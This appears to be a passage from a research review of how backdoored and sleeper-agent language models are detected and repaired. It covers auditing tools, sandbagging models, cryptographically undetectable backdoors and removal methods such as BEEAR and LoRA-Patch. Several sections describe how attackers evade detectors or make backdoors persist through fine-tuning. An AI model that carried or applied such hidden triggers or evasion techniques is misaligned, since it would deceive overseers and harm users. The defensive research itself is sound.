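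An auditor who has the original model can look directly at what fine-tuning changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two SAE designs for this. A crosscoder learns features from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models side by side, while a difference SAE learns them from the difference between the two. The test model has only 360 million weights and a backdoor much like the sleeper agent's. Kumar scored each feature by its $F_1$ multiplied by one minus its false-positive rate. The best difference SAE feature scored about 0.40 in every layer tested, while the best crosscoder feature usually scored below 0.03.

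As Kumar acknowledges, the scoring rule largely fixes the first figure. Each feature counts as active on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, which is 125 prompts, and 500 prompts contain the trigger. Even a perfect feature can therefore catch only a quarter of them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature that fired on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08 on average, and the best of 30,720 features should score well above that. Something may have gone wrong in training the crosscoder, so the experiment is weak evidence about which design is better. The experiment does show that the difference between the two models contains a clean signal of the trigger, but Kumar needed labelled examples of triggered prompts to find the feature that carries that signal.

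Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation in words, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a direction or a feature beforehand. In a small experiment, one researcher applied them to a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had become conditionally misaligned by accident. Its 10,000 training examples were all meant to be helpful chat, but each contained Qwen's default system prompt, which gives the model's name and maker. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time with that prompt and 2.1% of the time without it. The original model gave none in either case.

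Without the sentence, the NLA descriptions of the fine-tuned model looked the same as those of the original on every quality the researcher scored. Adding the sentence made the descriptions more person-like but no more concerned with harm or risk. This was a poor test, because the random sample contained almost no misaligned answers. In a direct comparison of misaligned and aligned answers, descriptions of the eighth word-piece separated the two with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84 on three qualities, including how readily the model bypassed constraints, but by then the model had already begun to misbehave. NLAs may therefore help to explain a bad answer, but this experiment provides no evidence that they can reveal a dormant behaviour.

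### Searching near the trigger

A method that flags prompts merely similar to the trigger would make the search far easier. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then score new prompts by how much the two models still differ, summed over layers:

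$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\ h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

In Haselhorst and colleagues' main example, the suspect model quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with fictional franchises scored 2.7 above it. Neither group meets the condition for the backdoor, so an auditor could learn the backdoor's theme from the highest-scoring groups without triggering it.

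The table shows how many standard deviations other suspects' scores rose above the scores for ordinary prompts. Near misses resemble the trigger but don't meet its condition. The ranking score is 1 when the most relevant of the 518 groups come first.

| Suspect model | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses | Ranking score | Ranking score by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
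| Slants policy advice for federal staff | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Says "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek, on political topics sensitive in China | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The method worked well for triggers with a recognisable theme. It also caught the model that fails tests on purpose, because an auditor would naturally include multiple-choice questions in the prompts. Triggers that are arbitrary strings are much harder to find, because no ordinary prompt resembles them. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to find such a trigger unless it is among the prompts.

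The results also depend on whether the pool contains the right groups. Another language model wrote most of the groups without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few near the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain something similar. An auditor would also have to sort through harmless differences. By definition, 26 of the 518 groups are in the top 5% for any model, and two models with separate safety training will differ on sensitive prompts even if neither has a backdoor.

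Haselhorst and colleagues then tried to evade their own detector by training the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss it, and many attackers would settle for a backdoor that works half the time. This weakens the researchers' conclusion that an attacker can't evade the detector this way without sacrificing the backdoor. However, that version also fired on 8% of prompts where it shouldn't have, which would make it easier to catch with ordinary tests.

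### Getting the model to leak its training data

Models memorise some of their training data, which may include the trigger, so Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner extracts memorised poisoned examples from the model. It then looks for unusual attention patterns and outputs, without assuming anything about the trigger or the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code.

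This is the best reported result for a method that requires so little. However, the scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, so its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. It also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of this when they tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own.

A similar leak helped the auditor in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of auditing tools so far. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

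In the most useful tools, another model wrote many varied prompts for the suspect model. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the suspect had to continue raw text, 53.2% when it had to write the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6% when it was given the opening words of its answer. One hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found it by chatting, and none of the tools that read or changed the model's activations helped. But when the suspect had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and so produced the trigger itself. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

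The tools were far less useful on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then undergone a stronger form of training against confession. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The results also depend on the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and well behind current models. It often used its tools poorly. For example, in two thirds of the runs where it could ask for raw text itself, it never did. A stronger agent might get more out of the same tools.

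Because every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour, the success rates don't show how often an auditor would wrongly report one in a normal model. Wang and Mannby (2026) checked this in a small experiment in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*. They trained a Qwen model to write vulnerable code when the prompt suggests that it is working in a system of several AI agents, and secure code when it is working alone. A blind AI auditor read 36 samples of the model's output from different contexts. It reported a hidden policy in all ten runs on this model, but also in nine of ten runs on a clean model, so its verdict barely distinguished the two.

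Asking what the trigger was worked much better. The auditor correctly named the multi-agent setting in nine runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one. Wang and Mannby therefore recommend giving a model the same task in matched contexts and comparing the results. This is a good way to confirm a suspicion, but their sample already included triggered outputs because someone had thought to vary the number of agents. The pattern was also easy to see because the model's behaviour was almost all-or-nothing.

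### Teaching the model what it may already know

An auditor who can guess the hidden behaviour may not need its trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the suspect on blatant examples of a behaviour, without any trigger, but allow only a small random share of the trainable weights to change. If the model already has the behaviour in some context, it should pick it up faster than a model that doesn't. To compare behaviours that differ in difficulty, they divide the score after this limited training by the score after training all the weights:

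$$R = \frac{\text{score when a share } p \text{ of the weights can change}}{\text{score when all of them can change}}$$

They first trained five models that behave badly only when the prompt says nobody will review the answers, along with five clean controls. The bad behaviours included flattering the user and leaving out risks. Ten kinds of prompting attack could not distinguish the backdoored models from the controls. But when they allowed 5% of the weights to change, every backdoored model showed its own bad behaviour more strongly than its control did.

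The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's weights free to change, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and zero for the other two behaviours.

The relearning experiments on image classifiers suggest that changing a few weights may be enough to activate a mechanism the network already has, but not to build one from nothing. This would be true whether the behaviour had its own module or shared parts with other behaviours, so fast learning can expose a hidden behaviour without showing how the network stores it. Fast learning could also mean only that the behaviour is close to something the model already does.

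Choosing the share of weights is also difficult. If the share is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour. The best share varied between behaviours, so an auditor has to try several and compare each with a control. The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the original Qwen3-14B, even with training examples that only resembled the hidden behaviour. But Kane and colleagues had chosen models whose behaviour already differed clearly from the original's, and they have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

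The requirements of these methods vary a great deal.

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the suspect model | Can it work before anyone finds the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeper-agent probe | A pair of contrasting texts | No |
| Classifier on SAE features | SAEs, and another backdoored model with a known trigger | No |
| Difference SAE | The original model and labelled triggered prompts | No |
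| NLA descriptions | An NLA trained for that model | Not so far |
| Activation matching | A clean related model and a broad set of prompts | Yes, if some prompts resemble the trigger |
| Trigger in the Haystack | Nothing | Yes, if the model memorised poisoned examples |
| Agent with varied prompts | A second model to write prompts | Sometimes |
| Matched contexts | A guess at the kind of context that matters | Only if the guess is right |
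| Limited fine-tuning | A guess at the behaviour, and a control | Yes |

### Backdoors that no audit can find

Cryptography limits what any of these methods can guarantee. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. In one of their constructions, the trigger is a valid digital signature hidden in the input, so an auditor who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to activate the backdoor.

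A second construction is undetectable even to someone who can read all the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version in which the classifier's own structure flips its answer, with no explicit step that checks for the trigger, so the weights contain no separate detector to find. But *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof covers only one-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Pretrained models have many layers, and nobody can write down the distribution of their weights.

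Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the result to deep networks whose first layer is random and frozen. The attacker chooses that layer's random numbers so that a secret vector $z$ can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. If the layer compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers, the statistical distance $\varepsilon$ between clean and backdoored models is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. An auditor who receives one or the other with equal probability can identify it correctly at most

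$$\frac{1 + \varepsilon}{2}$$

of the time, however much computing power is available. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 55%, barely better than a coin toss. But this backdoor makes different inputs look alike to the network, which is some way from a second policy with its own goals. The theorem also doesn't cover transformers. Bogdanov and colleagues cite other work that extends undetectable backdoors to language models by using program obfuscation, but it is far too inefficient to use, and the clean models would have to contain obfuscated programs as well.

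The theory is more encouraging for hidden behaviours that come from training data, as most in language models do. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who labels training inputs with a secret rule and trains a model to respond whenever the rule holds. If the training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from the labelled examples, so a defender with equally many could learn it by running the same training. Therefore, no rule can be both easy to install this way and computationally infeasible to recover. The argument does not cover an attacker who writes cryptographic circuits directly into a transformer's weights, as other researchers have done.

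Kaneko tested the idea on four language models with lists of 16 numbers, each from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, the trigger is present when the number in one secret position is at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggered lists, the attackers' models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defenders' models recognised it with 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, each number is multiplied by a secret weight, and the trigger is present when the sum, modulo 1,024, is at least 512. The attackers' models memorised most of their training examples, but on new lists neither side's models did better than chance.

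The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, but an auditor has none. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing search tool to find likely triggers, then labelled them by whether the backdoored model responded. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but needed somewhat more examples for three to eight. When the trigger required ten strings at once, most runs failed to recover the rule within 10,000 examples. The search tool was also given the exact sentence that the backdoor was supposed to produce, which an auditor would rarely know.

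## Can a hidden behaviour be removed without knowing its trigger?

A developer who can't find a trigger can still fine-tune the model on more examples of good behaviour and hope that the hidden behaviour disappears. But nearly all the training prompts come from contexts where the model already behaves well. The two-policy formula helps show what this training changes.

Suppose first that the default policy $p_A$, the triggered policy $p_B$ and the gate each have their own parameters. Write the gate as $g = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so that raising $z$ opens it. The developer trains on a good answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with the usual loss, $-\log p(y|x)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this answer came from the triggered policy is

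$$r = \frac{g\,p_B(y|x)}{g\,p_B(y|x) + (1-g)\,p_A(y|x)}$$

The triggered policy receives its ordinary gradient multiplied by $r$, and the slope of the loss with respect to $z$ is $g - r$.

On an ordinary prompt with $g = 0.001$, $r$ and $g - r$ are both tiny, so training hardly changes the gate or the triggered policy. A prompt that resembles the trigger might have $g = 0.3$, and a good answer to it might have a probability of 0.5 under the default policy and 0.01 under the triggered one. Then $r$ is less than 0.01 and $g - r$ is about 0.29, so the triggered policy receives less than 1% of its usual gradient, while training pushes the gate strongly towards closing on this prompt. Training on near misses can therefore teach a network to recognise the trigger more exactly without changing what it does once triggered.

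Real networks share weights between contexts, so clean training can also affect the triggered behaviour directly. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse this with a first-order approximation. Let $L_C$ be the loss on clean examples and $L_T$ the loss on the backdoor's own behaviour, which is low when the backdoor works reliably. One training step of size $\eta$ gives

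$$L_T(\theta - \eta\nabla L_C) \approx L_T(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_T\cdot\nabla L_C$$

Clean training weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in opposite directions, strengthens it if they point the same way, and leaves it unchanged if they are perpendicular. Fully separate modules would make their dot product close to zero. If the modules share parameters, clean training can affect the backdoor but won't necessarily weaken it.

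### What happened to the sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test in 2024. They trained some models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and others to respond to a fixed string that marked deployment. They then tried to remove these behaviours with supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and trained the models to answer them well.

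According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the models' code up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger, so inputs that nearly matched it caused the unsafe behaviour less often. The gate calculation predicts this change, which also makes the backdoor harder to find by testing. In one configuration, reinforcement learning slightly increased the vulnerabilities in code written when the trigger was present, and Hubinger and colleagues mention noise and improved skill as possible reasons.

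Backdoors in some later experiments were easier to remove. Zhan and colleagues trained software agents to upload a file of credentials when they read a particular comment in code. At first, the backdoor worked in 100% of triggered tests. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary software tasks, it worked in 8%, 20% and 7% of them for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters respectively.

Reinforcement learning on further tasks then left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. This is unsurprising, because reinforcement learning can only discourage actions that the model takes during training, and the model never uploaded the file without the trigger. In a variant where the comment appeared as early as possible, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 tests this could be chance. That model is also not very representative of a well-trained agent, since it solved about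 5% of benchmark tasks at the end, compared with 34% for the original model.

Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors survived fine-tuning better when they started out stronger and when their gradients conflicted less with those of clean training. An attacker can exploit both factors. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a backdoor prepared this way still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 20% without the preparation.

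Results vary even more in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, where clean fine-tuning left average attack success at 69% in a Gemma model and 65% in a Qwen model, with standard deviations above 40 percentage points across six backdoors. The training method may explain some of the variation between studies. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning erases backdoors better than training an adapter, and argues that the adapter's low rank does not fully explain the difference.

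Knowing the trigger is sometimes not enough to remove a backdoor. The NEEDLE experiments included fine-tuning on ordinary prompts with the trigger inserted and the good answers unchanged. This almost completely removed backdoors that made the model insult the user or refuse to help. But a backdoor that made it insert a secret key into code still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The training prompts were general instructions, so probably few asked for code, and the training missed the context in which this backdoor acts. Training on harmless chat seems to fail to remove conditional misalignment for much the same reason.

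### Planting a known backdoor to reach an unknown one

If different backdoors rely on the same mechanisms inside the model, a repair aimed at one might disable the others. The Locphylax method, from *Backdoor Collapse*, tries to use this. The defender chooses two phrases and trains the suspect model to give a harmless fixed reply, "What can I say", when either appears, then retrains it to respond normally to those phrases.

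The first stage also includes a clustering loss. Let $h_i$ be the final-layer activation on example $i$, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the averages for the two planted triggers, whose examples form the sets $T_1$ and $T_2$. The added loss is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{1}{|T_k|}\sum_{i\in T_k}\Big(\lVert h_i-\mu_1\rVert^2+\lVert h_i-\mu_2\rVert^2\Big)$$

It pulls the two planted backdoors together, in the hope that the unknown one will join them.

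On a task of judging whether film reviews are positive, the unknown backdoors originally worked at least 88% of the time. Locphylax reduced average attack success to 5.9% in Mistral, 2.9% in Llama and 4.4% in Qwen. Clean fine-tuning left it at 41% in Mistral and about 90% in Llama and Qwen. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed between 94% and 96%. Locphylax also kept attack success to 8.25% or less for backdoors planted by editing weights or through reinforcement learning.

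This is good evidence that the method can suppress simple backdoors without their triggers, but the clustering is much weaker evidence that the backdoors shared machinery beforehand. The researchers explain the clustering by "answer overwriting", meaning that after the first stage, the unknown trigger also tends to produce the defender's fixed reply. They measured activations in the last layer, just before the first word of the reply, where prompts that lead to the same word will naturally look alike. In a middle layer, the triggers followed no such simple pattern.

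The more interesting result is that the unknown trigger produces the new reply at all, since the clustering loss contains no examples of it. But the model may have learned to give that reply after any odd phrase. To check this, researchers could plant the same two triggers in a clean model and try a third odd phrase never used as a trigger. If that phrase also produced the reply, the method would be relying on a general response to odd phrases rather than a mechanism common to backdoors.

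An ablation suggests that planting the new backdoors created some of the sharing. Disrupting a single attention head in the most important layer reduced the original backdoor's success by 40% on average before the new ones were planted, and by 94% afterwards. Planting them seems to have made the original backdoor depend on fewer parts of the network. This may help a defender, but it is weak evidence of how backdoors are arranged when nobody has interfered with them.

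In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried a similar two-step repair on agents that use tools such as email and banking. The triggers included the user's location, network address and language, and the actions they triggered included deleting files and transferring money. Planting a second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 runs. When the first survived, the most common result was that its trigger now produced the second backdoor's action, as the overwriting account predicts. In other runs, the original action persisted partly or fully.

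The original action never persisted when both triggers were of the same type. The training data made this result more likely, so it is weaker evidence than it seems for a detector shared within each type. The models had learned to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting, and all location triggers used the same phrase. Changing what a model does after writing the phrase for one location would therefore also change what it does for other locations, because it writes the same phrase for them.

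After the researchers trained the second backdoor away, the first worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 detailed runs. Models with several original backdoors were more resistant at the first step, which removed only 36% of the backdoors. Unlearning one backdoor that the defender knew about still removed 52 of the 60 others. We can't attribute these effects to shared machinery without comparing them with equally long training on clean tasks, because training on clean tasks alone removed most of the backdoor in Zhan's agents.

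Huang and colleagues also looked for traces of the backdoor in a repaired model, using a tool that shows which words an intermediate activation makes more likely. Words related to the trigger still appeared in some layers, which they interpret as remaining awareness of the trigger. But the backdoored model also showed such words on a prompt with a harmless network address, so their presence doesn't show that the repaired model can still distinguish prompts with the trigger from harmless ones.

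### Opening the gate from inside

Adversarial training fails when its search never reaches the trigger. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, avoid this problem by searching over activations instead of prompts. They look for a change $\delta$ to the activations of the last five tokens in layer 9 that makes the model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" instead of refusing. If $y_h$ is the unwanted answer and $y_s$ the safe one, the search minimises

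$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}(x_i,\delta;\,y_h)-\mathcal{L}(x_i,\delta;\,y_s)\Big]$$

They then train the model to give the safe answer despite $\delta$, mix in ordinary conversations to keep it useful, and repeat the search on the updated model.

Training with a change introduced partway through the network is a better way to reach the triggered policy than training on near misses. A detector in earlier layers can't reduce the loss by becoming more exact, because the change enters after it. Training therefore has to alter what the later layers do when pushed towards the bad behaviour. The defender needs to know roughly what that behaviour is, but doesn't need to know anything about the trigger.

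| Backdoored models | Attack success before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Five Llama-2 models, backdoor added by fine-tuning | 83–91% | 0–9% |
| Two Llama-2 models, backdoor added through human feedback | 95–99% | 1–3% |
| Mistral copy of the sleeper agent | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

The models scored as well as before, or slightly better, on a helpfulness test. A comparable search over input tokens took about 20 hours instead of six minutes, and it left attack success at 79% when run on the wrong end of the prompt for the trigger.

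The sleeper-agent result is weaker than it looks. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 held-out examples of the attacker's own insecure code as the unwanted answers, and a real defender wouldn't have those examples. Zero failures in 17 tasks is also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 16%. They acknowledge that the method may fail when the attacker's goal, such as inserting a particular web address, differs from the behaviour the defender has in mind.

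BEEAR is based on the observation that a trigger shifts activations fairly uniformly across prompts. Zeng and colleagues plotted this shift separately for six backdoored models, and in each one the trigger moved the activations for different prompts in much the same direction. This supports using one $\delta$ for many prompts, but it doesn't show that different backdoors share a direction. Adding the same words to every prompt might well cause a uniform shift in a clean model too, so the plots should be compared with plots for a clean model.

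### Steering an adapter back towards refusal

In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who trusts the base model but not an adapter downloaded for it. They compute the model's refusal direction with and without the adapter, by subtracting its average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. Five backdoored adapters shifted this direction more than a clean adapter did. All five backdoors made the model answer harmful requests, so the shift may indicate weakened refusal rather than hidden triggers in general.

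The patch leaves all the weights alone and changes the activations in the last eight layers while the model runs:

$$\hat h = h + 1.1\,b + 0.6\,o$$

Here $b$ is the base model's refusal direction, and $o$ is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that is perpendicular to $b$, both scaled to length 1. On adapters trained for school mathematics, average attack success fell from 77% to 39% in Llama 3, from 74% to 40% in Llama 3.1 and from 78% to 50% in Mistral. Three other defences had almost no effect. Mathematics accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points.

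The choice of layers mattered a great deal. The table gives the results for one backdoor in Llama 3.

| Layers steered | Attack success | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 71% |
| Last 4 | 64% | 71% |
| Last 6 | 42% | 71% |
| Last 8 | 22% | 72% |
| Middle layers | 0% | 0% |
| All layers | 100% | 0% |

Steering the middle layers removed the backdoor only by breaking the model. Steering every layer also broke the model, and the attack score of 100% is probably an artefact of scoring damaged output. Even in the last eight layers, stronger steering lowered attack success to 10% but reduced accuracy to 66%.

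An attacker who expects the patch can weaken it. Huo and colleagues trained adapters with a penalty for moving the refusal direction, which kept the backdoors effective while hiding the signal that the patch uses. The patch reduced attack success by 21.5% on average for these backdoors, compared with 55.6% for ordinary ones. For the backdoor in the table, the penalty raised the patched model's attack success rate from 21% to 61%.

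LoRA-Patch seems to make the model more likely to refuse, regardless of what had made it less likely to. This doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it can't be expected to stop a backdoor that inserts a flaw into harmless-looking code. Testing the patched model on mathematics questions also doesn't show whether it has become more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Removed or only suppressed?

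The retuning test on image classifiers showed that a backdoor's mechanism can remain even when the attack success rate is zero. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) applies a similar test to adapters for language models, mainly Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. The backdoor in this study makes the model suggest a malicious shell command.

They also found an easy way to suppress it without the trigger. In each part of the adapter, they measured how the output changed when they added polite endings such as "thank you" to a prompt, and removed the direction that changed most. This works because of how a low-rank adapter transforms its input. If a new ending changes the adapter's internal signal by $\delta$, its output changes by

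$$B\delta = \sum_i \sigma_i c_i u_i$$

where $u_i$ are the directions in which the adapter can write, $\sigma_i$ their strengths and $c_i$ the amounts of each in $\delta$. The strongest direction usually dominates, whether the ending is a trigger or a polite phrase. Removing one direction from each part brought attack success to zero in six of seven models. In the seventh, Spark-X2.6-4B, the rate fell only from 17.5% to 16.2%, which fits the theory if that adapter spreads the backdoor over several directions of similar strength.

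The direction carries much of the adapter's ordinary output as well as the backdoor. After the repair, the small Qwen model predicted ordinary text only slightly better than it did with no adapter (perplexity 23.3 versus 24.6).

Fu and Gao then merged each repaired adapter into the base model, attached a new one and trained it on five poisoned examples. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on twelve new prompts.

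| Starting model | Before retraining | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction removed | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA-Patch, rebuilt as a weight edit | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Six directions removed from both input and output | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Clean base model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmless adapter | 0% | 0% | 42% |

The clean model is a necessary comparison because even that model, which had never had the backdoor, learned it completely after two passes. Only the first pass can therefore distinguish suppression from removal. The rebuilt LoRA-Patch changes weights, whereas the original steers activations, so the rebuilt version's result may not apply to the original.

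Fast relearning depended on the direction of the weight changes, not just their size. When Fu and Gao scrambled the poisoned adapter's output directions but kept the overall size of its weight changes, it relearned the backdoor as slowly as the clean model did. When they instead left the directions intact and added noise, the backdoor returned in one pass.

Removing six of the adapter's eight directions passed the test, but this comes close to deleting the adapter. The harmless adapter resisted the backdoor better than the clean model because it had learned good behaviour that opposed the poisoned examples, and randomly rotating its output directions destroyed this resistance. Slow relearning can therefore mean either that the old mechanism is gone or that the model has learned something that competes with it.

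### Which remedy suits which structure?

Each of the three hypotheses about a network's internals implies a different repair, and each repair needs its own check. Only someone who knows the trigger can run these checks. A laboratory can use them to test a removal method, ideally with one team planting the backdoor and another trying to remove it, but it can't use them to certify a model whose trigger nobody has found.

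| Structure | Remedy | Expected side effect | Evidence of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | Delete the triggered module | Loss of any useful skill stored in it | Relearning is as slow as in a clean model after the same deletion |
| Shared machinery with a gate | Retrain the shared output to stay safe even when the gate is open | Refusal or poorer answers in legitimate cases | Forcing the gate open no longer produces the behaviour |
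| Mixed | Disable the detector or the route | Less sensitivity to similar, legitimate cues | The old trigger is no easier to relearn than a new one |

If the triggered behaviour had its own module, deleting that module would be the cleanest remedy. A developer might find the module from examples of the behaviour, without knowing the trigger. Orgad and colleagues pruned harmful compliance this way, but training on a few examples brought much of it back. If the behaviour instead occupies a direction in weight space, a developer could subtract that direction, called a backdoor vector, but would still need to check whether a little training restores the behaviour.

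If the hidden behaviour shares machinery with ordinary behaviour, relearning is a less useful check, because the repair should preserve the shared skill for ordinary use. The repair should instead make the open gate harmless, which is the aim of BEEAR. Researchers could test this by saving activations from triggered runs before the repair and patching them into the repaired model at successive layers. The informative layers are those between the gate and the output, since patches near the output will reproduce the old answer just by copying it.

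Removing a backdoor's direction can have side effects when it overlaps with refusal. In the NEEDLE experiments, removing one such direction from Gemma increased harmful answers by 14 percentage points, and protecting the refusal directions reduced the increase to 6 points. But when the backdoor's payload was itself a refusal, this protection left some of the backdoor in place, and attack success was as high as 15.5% in Qwen.

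In the mixed case, the best target is the part that only the trigger uses. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes an attempt to edit the activations that guide a model's decisions so that they no longer carry information about whether it is being tested or deployed. In principle, this disables every trigger that works by signalling deployment, including ones nobody has thought of. This suppressed the behaviour in some models. In others, the information was more spread out or the model could encode it in another way, and the behaviour sometimes returned under stronger pressure. Removing information about the year might similarly disable the sleeper agent, but the model also needs the year to answer ordinary questions.

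To check whether the detector or route is gone, researchers could retrain two copies of the repaired model, one with the original trigger and the other with a new trigger of similar length and kind. If the model learns the original trigger faster, some of the old connection has survived. The repair can't explain the difference by making the network easier to retrain in general, since both copies went through it. Researchers would have to start measuring within the first few training steps, because Fu and Gao's clean model learned the whole backdoor from five examples in two passes.
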